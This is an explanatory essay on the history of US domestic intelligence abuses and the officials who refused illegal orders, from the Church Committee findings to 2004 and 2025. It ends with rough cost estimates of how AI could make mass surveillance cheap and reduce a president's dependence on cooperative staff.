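# What the history of intelligence oversight teaches about AI and the concentration of executive power

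## What US intelligence agencies did to Americans before 1976

From the 1930s to the 1970s, US intelligence agencies spied on large numbers of Americans, many of whom had broken no law, and in some cases tried to wreck their organizations, careers and marriages. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did the most, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts communications), the Army and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the tax authority) also ran their own programs. Nearly all of this was secret until the mid-1970s, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho spent more than a year examining their files. Congress and several presidents then created safeguards to prevent a repeat, including a special court, permanent oversight committees and auditors inside the agencies.

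The designers of those safeguards could assume that surveillance needs staff. Somebody has to steam open the letter, sit through the meeting and type up the report, and any of these people may be slow, refuse or call a newspaper. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) could do much of that work for a president without such delays, refusals or leaks. Whether the safeguards would still hold is a question about the concentration of executive power, which is a shift of real control over the state towards the head of the executive and away from the legislature, the courts and independent officials. Answering it requires some knowledge of what the safeguards were for.

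The fullest account is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee knew that the United States had persecuted dissenters before. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to criticize the government, and during the Second World War the government put 120,000 Japanese-Americans in camps. But officials mostly did those things in the open, under a statute or a public order, so the victims knew who had harmed them and could go to court. In contrast, someone who lost a job because the FBI had written anonymously to their employer might never suspect the FBI's involvement.

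The committee divided the agencies' activities into collection (using informants, tapping phones and opening mail), dissemination (sharing the results within the government and with the press) and covert action (using the results to disrupt groups or discredit people). It acknowledged that the three overlapped in practice. Officials passed around gossip from the files, and the agencies used it in anonymous letters.

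### What each agency collected

FBI headquarters alone held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972. A typical file covered more than one person or group, so the number of people involved was higher, and clerks could find any of them through a central name index. The Church Committee counted 740,000 FBI investigations into "subversive matters" and 190,000 into "extremist matters" between 1955 and 1975. The Bureau opened at least 130,000 first-class letters in eight cities between 1940 and 1966. At one point it had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

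The agencies relied far more on informants than on electronic surveillance. In a random sample of domestic intelligence cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. Informants attended meetings of the women's liberation movement, and one resulting report named every woman present. Another concluded that the movement wanted to give women more than the "humdrum existence" of a housewife, but recommended continuing the investigation.

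CIA officers opened and photographed nearly 250,000 first-class letters between 1953 and 1973 and used them to build a computer index of almost 1.5 million names. The intercepted letters included one to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president. From 1967 to 1973, the CIA also ran Operation CHAOS, which looked for foreign direction behind domestic dissent. The agency indexed some 300,000 people in a computer system for the operation and kept separate files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 domestic groups. The CIA is a foreign intelligence service, and its charter forbids this kind of work at home.

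Through Operation SHAMROCK, the NSA obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The Church Committee's summary dates the program from 1947 to 1975. Its more detailed staff report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, puts the start in August 1945, seven years before the NSA existed, when Army codebreakers asked the companies for access to foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that the arrangement would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies went ahead after the government assured them that they would be protected. They asked for more assurances in 1947, received them again in 1949, and as far as the committee could tell never raised the matter afterwards. In the program's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The NSA never told the companies that its analysts were reading Americans'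 telegrams and sending reports on them to other agencies.

Army intelligence kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971. Its agents had instructions to gather anything that related "even remotely" to people active in communities where disorder might break out. They went to a Halloween party for elementary school children in Washington because a local "dissident" might be there. They also attended a priests' conference on birth control and kept files on a senator and a congressman who had gone to peaceful political meetings.

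The IRS created intelligence files on more than 11,000 individuals and groups between 1969 and 1973 and started tax investigations on political grounds. This is the smallest figure in this section, but being audited is a punishment whatever the auditor finds. FBI agents once obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an IRS investigation to keep that person away from the Democratic National Convention.

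### How narrow programs widened

Many of these programs started with a purpose that most people would accept, such as catching spies or preventing violence. The NSA's watch list, a set of names and phrases that analysts looked for in intercepted messages, later moved far from its original purpose. In the early 1960s, the FBI supplied names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service used the list to look for threats to the president. These requests were occasional, and the Church Committee found no systematic listing of Americans at that stage.

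In October 1967, as protests against the Vietnam War grew, an Army general asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were controlling American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official recalled the request as unprecedented. Agencies began sending the NSA hundreds of Americans' names. In 1969, a charter gave the program the codename MINARET and expanded it to cover people whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", whether or not foreigners were involved. By 1973, about 1,200 American names had been on the civil disturbance list at some point, about 950 of them supplied by the FBI. The NSA issued about 2,000 reports based on those names. The Church Committee found no evidence in this material of significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them.

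The NSA's own technology also widened its surveillance of Americans. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals being arranged from public telephone booths in New York, but decided it could not legally tap the booths. It turned to the NSA, which monitored the international circuits instead. Those circuits carried calls from cities all over the country, so a request about a few telephones gave the NSA access to many strangers' conversations.

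Vague terms also allowed agencies to investigate more people. Robert Jackson, as attorney general, warned in 1940 that the law had no definite standard for what was "subversive", as it did for murder or theft, and that people in office tend to find subversion in anyone who wants to replace them. "Foreign intelligence" was no clearer, because its meaning changed from year to year with what policymakers wanted to know. Under its theory of "infiltration", the FBI targeted any group that a suspect group might be trying to influence, and in the mid-1960s this led it to investigate every "free university" in the country.

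The FBI also kept cases open after finding no evidence of Communist ties. It spent over 25 years investigating whether the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had Communist connections, even though, according to a report from the first year, the organization tended to avoid Communists. When the New York field office concluded that one adviser to Martin Luther King Jr. was not a Communist sympathizer, headquarters replied that there was no substantial evidence that the adviser was *anti*-Communist, and told the office to continue.

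Tom Charles Huston, a Nixon aide who had tried in 1970 to get more illegal domestic spying authorized, warned the committee in his testimony that such surveillance could spread. Agents could start by watching a young bomber, move on to a young picketer, and end up watching anyone with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

### What presidents received, and what the agencies hid from them

The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted, and sometimes encouraged, agencies to handle essentially political intelligence.

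Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of citizens who had sent the White House telegrams opposing his defense policy. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI from 1924 until 1972, wrote to Truman's aides about unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans. He wrote to Eisenhower's aides about the social contacts that Eleanor Roosevelt and a Supreme Court justice had with foreign officials. The Kennedy administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a law firm. Lyndon Johnson requested "name checks" on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election, and received political reports on that year's Democratic convention from FBI electronic surveillance. Nixon authorized a wiretap program that gave the White House information about another Supreme Court justice. These cases vary considerably in seriousness, and in some the president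 seems to have received the information more than sought it, but all six consecutive presidents, four Democrats and two Republicans, accepted it.

The agencies also hid some of their activities from presidents. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and the CIA signed a document for Nixon, part of what became the Huston Plan, on the options for more domestic intelligence. It correctly stated that opening mail was illegal, falsely stated that the practice had stopped, and proposed resuming it. Nixon approved the proposal but withdrew his approval five days later. CIA officers kept opening letters throughout, so his decisions had no effect on the practice.

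The NSA hid the watch list through its record-keeping. When analysts intercepted a message between two Americans, they marked it Top Secret, left out any mention of the NSA, gave it no serial number and kept it out of the regular files. From 1969 they did the same with any message the program picked up that was to, from or about an American. The Justice Department official in charge of criminal prosecutions learned of the watch list only in 1973, through inquiries in a criminal case. The attorney general then said the list was of "questionable legality", and the NSA dropped it.

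Anyone designing a check has to deal with both agencies that deceive the president and presidents who ask agencies for an opponent's files. Giving the president more control over an agency is the obvious remedy for the first problem, but it makes the second more dangerous.

### COINTELPRO and the campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's name for its covert action against Americans between 1956 and 1971. The Church Committee reported that the Bureau began it partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that had made it harder to prosecute dissidents openly. The program first targeted the Communist Party, then spread to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black nationalist organizations and the student "New Left". The committee's staff report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), lists the program's purposes,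 starting with national security and the prevention of violence and ending with maintaining "the existing social and political order".

The methods ranged from petty to vicious. Agents wrote anonymous letters to get people fired and to break up marriages. One field office reported that its letter accusing a woman of infidelity had "contributed very strongly" to the end of her marriage. To disrupt a demonstration, agents filled in housing forms with false addresses, which people then went looking for. They falsely labeled members of violent groups as government informants, which could get them beaten or killed. They wrote to the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers, a black militant party, had "a hit out for you", in the stated hope that the leader would retaliate.

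The FBI's campaign against King combined collection, dissemination and covert action. A House committee reinvestigated King's murder in the late 1970s, and its report, the National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination*, traces the campaign through the FBI's internal memos. In 1962 the Bureau opened a security investigation of King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, because it suspected that two of his advisers were Communists. The Atlanta field office reported that April that Communists had no significant influence on King, but Hoover still had King's name put on a list of people to watch in a national emergency.

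In August 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division reviewed the Communist Party's efforts among black Americans and judged them largely unsuccessful. Hoover replied that the memo reminded him of earlier memos in which he had been told that Fidel Castro was not a Communist. Within about a week, just after Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech, the division's head, William Sullivan, said Hoover was right and called King "the most dangerous Negro of the future in this Nation", although nobody had found new evidence. In sworn testimony fifteen years later, agents from the division said their first judgment had been their honest professional view and that they still held it.

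From October 1963 to June 1966 the FBI ran extensive electronic surveillance of King. Attorney General Robert Kennedy authorized it at the start, although a 1954 memorandum allowed Hoover to plant microphones without asking any attorney general. Agents were first told to listen for Communist contacts, but collecting material for scandal soon became a major aim. In December 1963 FBI officials from Washington and Atlanta met to discuss "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader". Within two weeks Sullivan had approved a proposal to consider promoting a replacement for King.

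The Bureau then sent long reports on King's private life and advisers to officials around Washington, briefed members of Congress and fed stories to friendly newspapers. It also tried to interfere with fundraising and with universities' plans to award King degrees. In November 1964 somebody at the FBI mailed King a tape from the surveillance with an anonymous letter, which gave him 34 days and said "There is but one way out for you." King and his advisers read it as a demand for suicide. The House committee could not establish who was personally responsible for the letter, though it found what appeared to be a copy in Sullivan's files. It found no evidence that anyone at the FBI had intentionally helped bring about King's murder in April 1968.

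The House committee concluded that the campaign against King was as long and intense as it was only because Hoover personally loathed King, who had criticized the Bureau in public. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain COINTELPRO as a whole. Field offices drafted virtually all the proposals and headquarters reviewed them, year after year, against targets from the Klan to student newspapers. Hoover's grudge mattered so much because he already had an organization that would act on it.

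### What the spying produced

The FBI's domestic intelligence work produced very little for its size. Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI conducted over 500,000 investigations of people and groups on the theory that they might try to overthrow the government. That figure is somewhat inflated because it counts separately the leads that different field offices followed in the same case. Over the same period, the government prosecuted no one under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow.

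The best evidence on whether the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations produced results comes from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, whose findings the Church Committee reported. Of 17,528 such investigations of individuals in 1974, an estimated 1.3 percent, or roughly 230, ended in prosecution and conviction. Convictions may be the wrong measure of work that aims at prevention, but the auditors also looked for advance warning and found that the FBI had learned beforehand of any activity, legal or illegal, in about 2 percent of cases. The FBI complained that the study concentrated on individuals and neglected groups. The auditors answered that they had sampled enough files on organizations to see the same pattern, and that most of the warnings they found concerned speeches, demonstrations and meetings.

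Domestic intelligence did have successes. Informants revealed a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, and a routine check of FBI files uncovered a plot to assassinate a visiting head of state. The FBI attributed 89 bombings to terrorism in 1975. The committee therefore wanted to keep domestic intelligence but limit it to investigating conduct, not opinions or associations. The successes came from watching violent people, and they do little to justify the files on everyone else.

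The programs continued despite poor results. The FBI budgeted over $7 million for domestic security informants in fiscal year 1976, more than twice what it spent on informants against organized crime.

### Why the existing checks failed

The agencies formally answered to the president, the attorney general, Congress and the courts, but the committee found that none of the four had done much to control them.

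Presidents and attorneys general gave the agencies broad mandates or pressed them for quick results, and then did not ask about their methods. The rules that existed were weak. Since 1940 the FBI had needed the attorney general's written approval for a wiretap without a warrant, but it often ignored the requirement or obtained the approval afterwards. The NSA had no statutory charter. Its general counsel told the committee that no statute limited its interception work, and that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, did not apply when the NSA intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence.

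Members of Congress seldom asked how the agencies spent their appropriations, and some had pushed for more investigation of supposed Communists in the civil rights movement. Others could not believe the agencies were doing such things. Senator Philip Hart, who sat on the committee, recalled that members of his family had told him for years that the FBI was doing exactly this, and that he had assured them they were wrong.

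Courts rarely heard cases about this surveillance because people who don't know they are being watched don't sue. In one criminal prosecution where the NSA reported that it had conducted surveillance, the government dropped the charges. Even a clear ruling could have no effect. In 1954 the Supreme Court denounced the planting of a microphone in a defendant's bedroom. Within weeks the attorney general told the FBI that the decision did not cover national security cases, and left the use of microphones to the Bureau's "intelligent restraint".

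Officials inside the agencies rarely discussed whether their actions were legal. Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anyone, including himself, ask whether a course of action was lawful. CIA officials knew that opening mail was a crime, and worried about its "flap potential", meaning the trouble it would cause if it became public.

The committee doubted that exposure alone would prevent a recurrence, and asked for clear legal standards with effective oversight behind them. Congress had already made a start, and the main additions since then are these:

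- 1974: The Privacy Act restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights.
- 1976: Attorney General Edward Levi issues the first public guidelines for FBI domestic security investigations.
- 1976: President Gerald Ford's Executive Order 11905 limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans.
- 1976: The Senate creates a permanent intelligence committee, and the House follows in 1977.
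- 1976: The Tax Reform Act tightens the rules on who in government may see a tax return.
- 1976: Congress limits future FBI directors to a single ten-year term.
- 1978: The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires orders from a new secret court for much national security surveillance inside the United States.
- 1978: The Inspector General Act places auditors who report to both the agency head and Congress in a dozen departments and agencies.
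- 1980: The Intelligence Oversight Act obliges the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed.
- 1981: President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 sets the general rules for intelligence collection that, with amendments, still apply.
- 1989: Congress gives the CIA an inspector general whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.
- 1998: The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act gives intelligence staff a legal route to the two committees.
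- 2004: Congress creates the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and makes it an independent agency in 2007.
- 2008: Section 702 of FISA permits the targeting of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, under rules that the FISA Court reviews each year.
- 2015: The USA FREEDOM Act ends the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and brings outside lawyers into some FISA Court cases.

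## When officials refused illegal orders, and when they did not

The formal checks mostly failed before 1976, but officials sometimes refused orders, and a few times they stopped what had been ordered. Their refusals are one part of bureaucratic friction, which is the delay, cost, refusal and leaking that occur because an order must pass through many people before it takes effect. Nobody designed this friction as a safeguard. How well it worked depended a great deal on who refused, and often very little on whether the law supported them.

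### J. Edgar Hoover and the Huston Plan

By 1970 the main obstacle to more illegal spying by the FBI was J. Edgar Hoover, who had earlier approved much of it. Hoover had ordered an end to the Bureau's break-ins in 1966 and had cut back its wiretaps and microphones. The Church Committee's *National Security, Civil Liberties, and the Collection of Intelligence* (1976), a staff report on the Huston Plan, gathered several explanations from Hoover's colleagues, none of which was that he had changed his mind about the law. They said that Senate hearings on wiretapping had turned public opinion against such methods, and that better security at the targets had made burglars easier to catch. They also noted that Hoover had turned 70, so his job came up for renewal every year and a scandal could end it.

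In 1967 the NSA's director and its top civilian, Louis Tordella, spent two and a half hours trying to persuade Hoover to restore some of the old methods. Hoover agreed, but a few days later he changed his mind and said he would help only if the president or the attorney general ordered it. Tordella dropped the matter, later explaining that he couldn't ask the country's chief law enforcement officer to approve something illegal. Hoover's demand stalled the NSA for three years because nobody wanted to seek such an order.

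Tom Charles Huston, a young Nixon aide who wanted more surveillance of protesters, set out to get that order from the president. William Sullivan, Hoover's head of domestic intelligence, was his secret ally. On June 5, 1970, Nixon told the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that their intelligence on radicals was inadequate, and asked them for a report. Their staffs wrote a 43-page report with options for lifting restrictions on wiretaps, mail opening, burglary and campus informants.

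Hoover at first refused to sign it. According to Sullivan, he said he had approved such things for years but "we are apt to get caught". He was still willing to continue, "providing somebody higher than myself approves of it". He settled for adding footnotes. In one, he objected that opening mail was illegal and that the Post Office would probably leak it to the press. In another, he wrote that the FBI did not want to do more wiretapping itself but would not oppose other agencies doing their own with the attorney general's permission.

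*Spying on Americans* (Prados and Nichter, 2020) argues that these footnotes changed the decision for Nixon. He had expected to tick boxes on an agreed document, but would now be approving intrusive measures over the FBI's written objections.

Nixon approved the recommendations anyway. Huston had written in his covering memo that burglary was "clearly illegal" but also the most productive tool available, and on July 14 the White House chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote back with the president's approval. Huston had wanted Nixon to tell Hoover in person, but Nixon was too busy, so Huston signed the instructions that went to the four agencies on July 23. General Donald Bennett of the Defense Intelligence Agency and an assistant joked that the White House had "passed that one down about as low as it could go".

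Hoover "went through the ceiling", in Sullivan's words, and walked over to see the attorney general, John Mitchell, who had never heard of the plan. Mitchell sided with Hoover and told him to wait until Nixon got back from California. Hoover then stated in writing that he opposed the plan, but that the FBI was "prepared to implement the instructions of the White House at your direction". He added that he would keep asking for Mitchell's specific authorization in individual cases. Hoover was offering to comply on terms that would have put Mitchell on record as authorizing the burglaries.

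On July 27 Mitchell told Nixon that the risk of disclosure outweighed anything the plan might achieve, and Nixon revoked it. The plan is usually said to have lasted five days, counting from the July 23 instructions rather than from Nixon's approval. The agencies had returned their copies by the end of July 28, but marks on the paper showed that they had first removed the staples and photocopied them. Mitchell later testified that he had objected to the break-ins and mail opening themselves. But he had learned from the plan that agencies had opened mail illegally in the past, and he did not investigate.

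Huston was furious, and on August 5 he wrote to Haldeman, "At some point, Hoover has to be told who is President." Haldeman did nothing, and within a week Huston was working under someone else.

Hoover acted out of rivalry as well as fear. That spring he had broken off formal contact with the CIA because one of its officers would not name a source inside the FBI, and he disliked the plan's proposal for a permanent committee of all the agencies. When the White House set up a similar committee that December, he at first refused to provide staff. He later sent two analysts, whom most of the other participants thought poor, and the committee never did much beyond writing reports.

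Hoover's victory was limited. The CIA went on opening mail until 1973, and the NSA's watch list kept growing. The FBI itself lowered the minimum age of its campus informants from 21 to 18, one of the changes Sullivan's staff had wanted from the plan. It also opened about 4,000 cases on Black student unions and similar groups, whether or not they had been involved in any disorder. It opened another 6,500 on members of Students for a Democratic Society, a New Left organization. An FBI witness who testified to the Church Committee did not believe that anyone had told Nixon about this expansion.

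The armed services' refusal to collect domestic intelligence for the Huston Plan held better than any other in 1970. Haldeman had told Huston that Nixon wanted the military to do so, but the services' representatives objected, and Huston left the restriction on military collection in place. Colonel John Downie said that the Army "would keep the hell out". Existing law had not stopped the Army from building files on civilians, but a Senate subcommittee was investigating those files at the time, and Downie later admitted that the Army would have resisted far less without the investigation.

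Some officials withdrew, but the drafting continued. An Air Force colonel stopped attending after the first drafting meeting because the proposals were illegal. Donald Moore, a senior FBI official, asked Sullivan to excuse him, and Sullivan replied, "Suit yourself."

### The Justice Department and the NSA in 2004

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept, without court orders, communications entering or leaving the United States that the agency linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected metadata (records of who contacted whom and when, without the contents) in bulk. FISA made electronic surveillance a crime unless a statute authorized it, so the administration needed a legal argument for the program.

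The White House decided who could know about the program. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer it admitted from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch. Yoo's superior did not know he was working on it. Yoo argued that FISA did not cover wartime operations. He did not mention that FISA allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war, a provision that makes little sense if the statute does not apply in wartime.

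Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, two lawyers who took over the work, noticed the omission and also found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing. According to the ABA Journal's *Justice officials threatened mass resignation over retroactive approval of NSA program*, the disputed activities included the bulk collection of metadata for purely domestic calls and emails.

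The program needed renewal by March 11, 2004, and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care. His deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general and refused to certify the program as lawful. Vice President Dick Cheney told Comey that he was putting thousands of lives at risk. On the evening of March 10, Bush's chief of staff and the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, took the renewal document to the hospital for Ashcroft to sign. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was now the attorney general.

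The famous refusal to sign achieved nothing by itself. The next morning Bush renewed the program, with Gonzales signing in place of the attorney general. Bush asserted in the new document that his powers as commander in chief overrode FISA.

The prospect of resignations was harder to ignore. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Comey believed that several other senior officials and much of his own staff would resign too. At about 1:30 in the morning on March 12, the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, wrote by hand that he was "forced to withdraw the FBI from participation in the program" and would resign if the president ordered the Bureau to continue. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone later that morning. Comey got the impression that Bush's staff had not fully informed the president of the objections.

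Even then the outcome was uncertain. Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating, because Goldsmith advised him that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch. On March 16 Gonzales wrote to Comey that Bush had settled the question. The next day Bush decided to modify some of the disputed activities and end others. The record doesn't prove that the threatened resignations caused the reversal, but the White House had known the legal arguments since December, which suggests that the arguments alone were not enough.

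The most visible change was to internet metadata. According to a timeline that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compiled from a leaked history by the NSA's inspector general, Bush withdrew the authority to collect these records in bulk on March 19 and gave the NSA a week to stop. The Justice Department and the NSA "immediately began efforts to recreate this authority", according to the same history, as quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013). On July 14 a judge of the secret FISA Court signed an order that let the bulk collection resume, less than four months after it had stopped.

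Some critics therefore think that the officials who threatened to resign get too much credit. Salon's *George W. Bush's false heroes* (2014) points out that the Justice Department went on to argue that the judge had no power to decide for herself whether so much data was relevant to terrorism investigations. The criticism is fair but incomplete. The officials had objected that parts of the program had no legal basis, and they did get a judge involved, who added restrictions on how analysts could search the records. They had not set out to end bulk collection, and it continued. The NSA kept collecting telephone metadata and the contents of messages on the president's authority alone until court orders replaced that authority, in May 2006 for the metadata and January 2007 for the contents.

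### The Treasury and Social Security in 2025

In January 2025 President Donald Trump gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then led by Elon Musk, the job of modernizing the government's software. Its staff asked for access to databases of personal information on most Americans. These requests tested whether an official could keep such data from people the White House had sent, although the administration said it wanted efficiency and what followed was not a spying program like the FBI's.

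The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles about 90 percent of federal payments. On January 24 the department's chief of staff told senior officials to let DOGE into the payment systems so that it could freeze payments by the US Agency for International Development. David Lebryk, a career official who was then acting secretary, replied that he did not believe the Treasury had the "legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency", according to *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026), a chronology by the campaign group Revolving Door Project. A DOGE representative, Tom Krause, pressed him again the next day. Lebryk, who had worked at the department for more than 30 years, retired soon afterwards.

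The access went ahead. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that one DOGE employee at the Treasury could view, copy and print data in three payment systems at various times in January and February. For one of the systems, staff also gave this person the ability to change and delete data, apparently by mistake, though GAO found no sign of any changes. Lebryk's refusal delayed the access by a week at most, since it began in January. A court did more to limit it. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who had signed the FISA Court's metadata order in 2004, had restricted read-only access to Krause and one colleague, who had already left.

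At the Social Security Administration, the acting commissioner, Michelle King, refused to let DOGE see confidential records and had left the job by mid-February. AP's *Social Security head steps down over DOGE access of recipient information* (2025) cites two people who said that her refusal led to her departure, but an administration official told CBS News, in *Social Security Administration acting commissioner steps down*, that the White House had replaced her before she resigned. Her replacement, Leland Dudek, came from inside the agency and gave DOGE access to the records, according to OPB's *Supreme Court grants DOGE access to confidential Social Security records* (2025).

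A federal judge then restricted the access to protect people's privacy. On June 6 the Supreme Court suspended those restrictions while the case continued, with three justices dissenting, Bloomberg Government reported in *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data* (2025). That order did not finally settle whether the access was lawful, so King and Lebryk are best described as officials who refused what they believed was unlawful, though no court had yet forbidden it.

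Lebryk raised a legal objection and lost his post. He told NPR (2025) that he had sworn his oath to the Constitution and that it had mattered to him to the end. The comparison with 1970 is uncomfortable, because Hoover got a president to back down even though he had approved burglaries for years and worried mainly about being caught.

### What made a refusal effective

Four circumstances explain most of the difference between officials who refused illegal orders and those who did not. Officials were more likely to refuse if they were hard to replace, had an ally close to the president, could credibly threaten to expose the order, or controlled something needed to carry it out.

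| Who refused | Hard to replace? | Ally near the president? | Could threaten exposure? | Did the order depend on them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover, 1970 | Yes, director since 1924 | Yes, Mitchell | Yes, by leaking | For FBI operations, but not for the CIA's mail opening | Nixon revoked the plan, and the CIA kept opening mail |
| The armed services, 1970 | Yes, as institutions | To some extent, since Huston agreed with them | Yes, with Senate hearings pending | Yes | The military stayed out |
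| Justice Department and FBI leaders, 2004 | Yes, as a group | They reached Bush directly | Yes, by resigning together | Partly | Bush changed the program, and bulk collection of internet metadata resumed under a court order |
| Lebryk and King, 2025 | No, both held acting posts | Apparently not | The press reported the disputes anyway | No | DOGE got access |

The table covers only a handful of famous cases. It would not include an official who quietly delayed the paperwork for six months, so it may understate how much ordinary foot-dragging achieved. It probably understates obedience even more, because most of the people who opened letters or wrote up informants' reports left no record of having considered refusing.

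The last of the four circumstances deserves the most attention when designing safeguards. Hoover could obstruct FBI wiretaps because his agents would have to install them, but he could not obstruct the CIA's mail opening because the CIA had its own people at the post office. In 2004 the FBI's withdrawal would have hurt the program, since FBI agents followed up the NSA's leads, but the NSA could have kept collecting without them. Access to a database in 2025 required even less cooperation, because one willing administrator could grant it. If AI agents replace the staff who carry out orders, officials may lose this leverage altogether.

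The threat of exposure deters a president only if publicity would hurt him. Nixon's plan involved burglary and had to stay secret. Trump had announced DOGE's mission on the first day of his term, and DOGE kept its access after the press reported that Lebryk and King had left. A safeguard that relies on whistleblowers or journalists works only if the public, or somebody with power, reacts.

The need for a signature mattered surprisingly often. The NSA gave up in 1967 rather than ask anyone senior to approve a crime, and Hoover's 1970 letter would have made Mitchell answerable case by case. But in 2004 the requirement stopped working as a check once the White House accepted a different official's signature. A rule that a named official must approve an operation therefore also needs strict limits on who may sign in that official's place.

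Officials also cannot refuse to support an operation they do not know about. The NSA's program ran for about two years before Justice Department lawyers other than Yoo challenged its legal basis. By telling few people about the program, the White House could avoid refusals without dismissing anyone.

Finally, it mattered whether officials refused together. The Treasury and Social Security each lost one acting head, and the administration carried on without them. In 2004, an election year, Bush faced losing much of the Justice Department's leadership and the FBI's director at once.

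### The case for more presidential control

One could also draw nearly the opposite lesson from this history, that the agencies did so much damage because nobody controlled them. On that reading, a safeguard that makes officials harder to command would protect an official like Hoover as well as one like Lebryk. The history therefore gives some support to the unitary executive theory, the constitutional view that the president must control everything the executive branch does, usually through the power to dismiss officials.

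In 1970 the CIA hid from Nixon that it was already opening mail, and it continued after he withdrew his permission. Huston said afterwards that he hadn't known about COINTELPRO either. He told the Church Committee that an agency happy with a program had no reason to mention it to a president who might say no. He also thought the White House might have trusted the agencies less if it had known that they were already using these methods and still not curbing the unrest.

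History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*, an extract from a New York Times report, describes a "gap" between what Bush had authorized the NSA to collect and what it was collecting. In 2004, Bush tried to approve the extra collection retroactively.

Presidents who learned what the agencies were doing, or wanted to do, did not reliably stop it. Nixon read that mail opening was illegal and approved it anyway. He reversed himself because two powerful subordinates objected. With firmer control over Hoover, he would presumably have got the whole Huston Plan, including burglaries. In written answers to the committee in 1976, he still maintained that a president could lawfully authorize acts that would be illegal if anyone else undertook them.

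The agencies sometimes acted in line with the White House's wishes. The FBI opened its 10,500 new cases after Nixon personally asked Hoover, in August 1970, to intensify the investigation of extremist groups. Johnson and Nixon both kept demanding evidence that foreign governments were behind the protests, and the agencies kept reporting that they couldn't find much. The agencies' analysts were right, and more obedient ones might have told the president what he wanted to hear.

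So the argument seems right about information and mostly wrong about control. A president who knew about the mail opening could have ended it, and an agency should not be able to hide such a program from the president or continue it after an order to stop. It doesn't follow that the president should be able to start one just as easily. The Church Committee wanted tighter control, but warned that this risked tyranny unless the agencies, the president, the Justice Department, Congress and the courts shared that control. One way to apply that advice is to let the president halt an intelligence operation without anyone else's approval, but require the agreement of someone the president cannot readily replace before a domestic one begins.

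## How AI lowers the cost of surveillance and the need for willing staff

AI may let a government run domestic operations with far fewer people, and any rule about who must approve those operations has to work under that condition. The old agencies were slowed by the expense of having people do the reading and listening, and by the need for cooperation from those people, who could refuse or talk. AI weakens both constraints, but the case that it lowers the cost is much stronger than the case that it reduces the need for cooperation.

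### The price of reading everyone's messages

The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters. If each ran to 500 tokens, a language model would have to process 125 million tokens to read them all. A token is a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. At $1 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost $125 to process. The letter length and the price are both round assumptions. A better model might cost ten times as much, which would still be a negligible expense for an intelligence agency.

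This saving is smaller than it looks. Over twenty years, 250,000 letters is about 34 a day, and a clerk spending two minutes on each could have read them all in about four years of full-time work. Getting the letters was harder, because people at the post office had to intercept and open them, which a language model can't do.

The savings matter more at a scale that no agency of the period could have attempted. Suppose that 330 million people each send 40 messages a day, at 30 tokens a message. That makes 13.2 billion messages and about 396 billion tokens a day. At the same assumed price, running all of them through a model would cost roughly $145 million a year, or 44 cents for each person watched. Human readers who managed 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would have to number about 2.5 million to keep up. That is not far short of the whole federal bureaucracy, which has nearly 3 million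 employees according to Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. (Alan Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota and once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division.)

The FBI budgeted a little over $7 million for domestic security informants in 1976, or about $40 million in today's money. A program that processed every message in the country would cost three or four times what the Bureau spent on informants inside a limited number of political groups. This comparison slightly understates what informants offered, because they could attend meetings where nobody wrote anything down.

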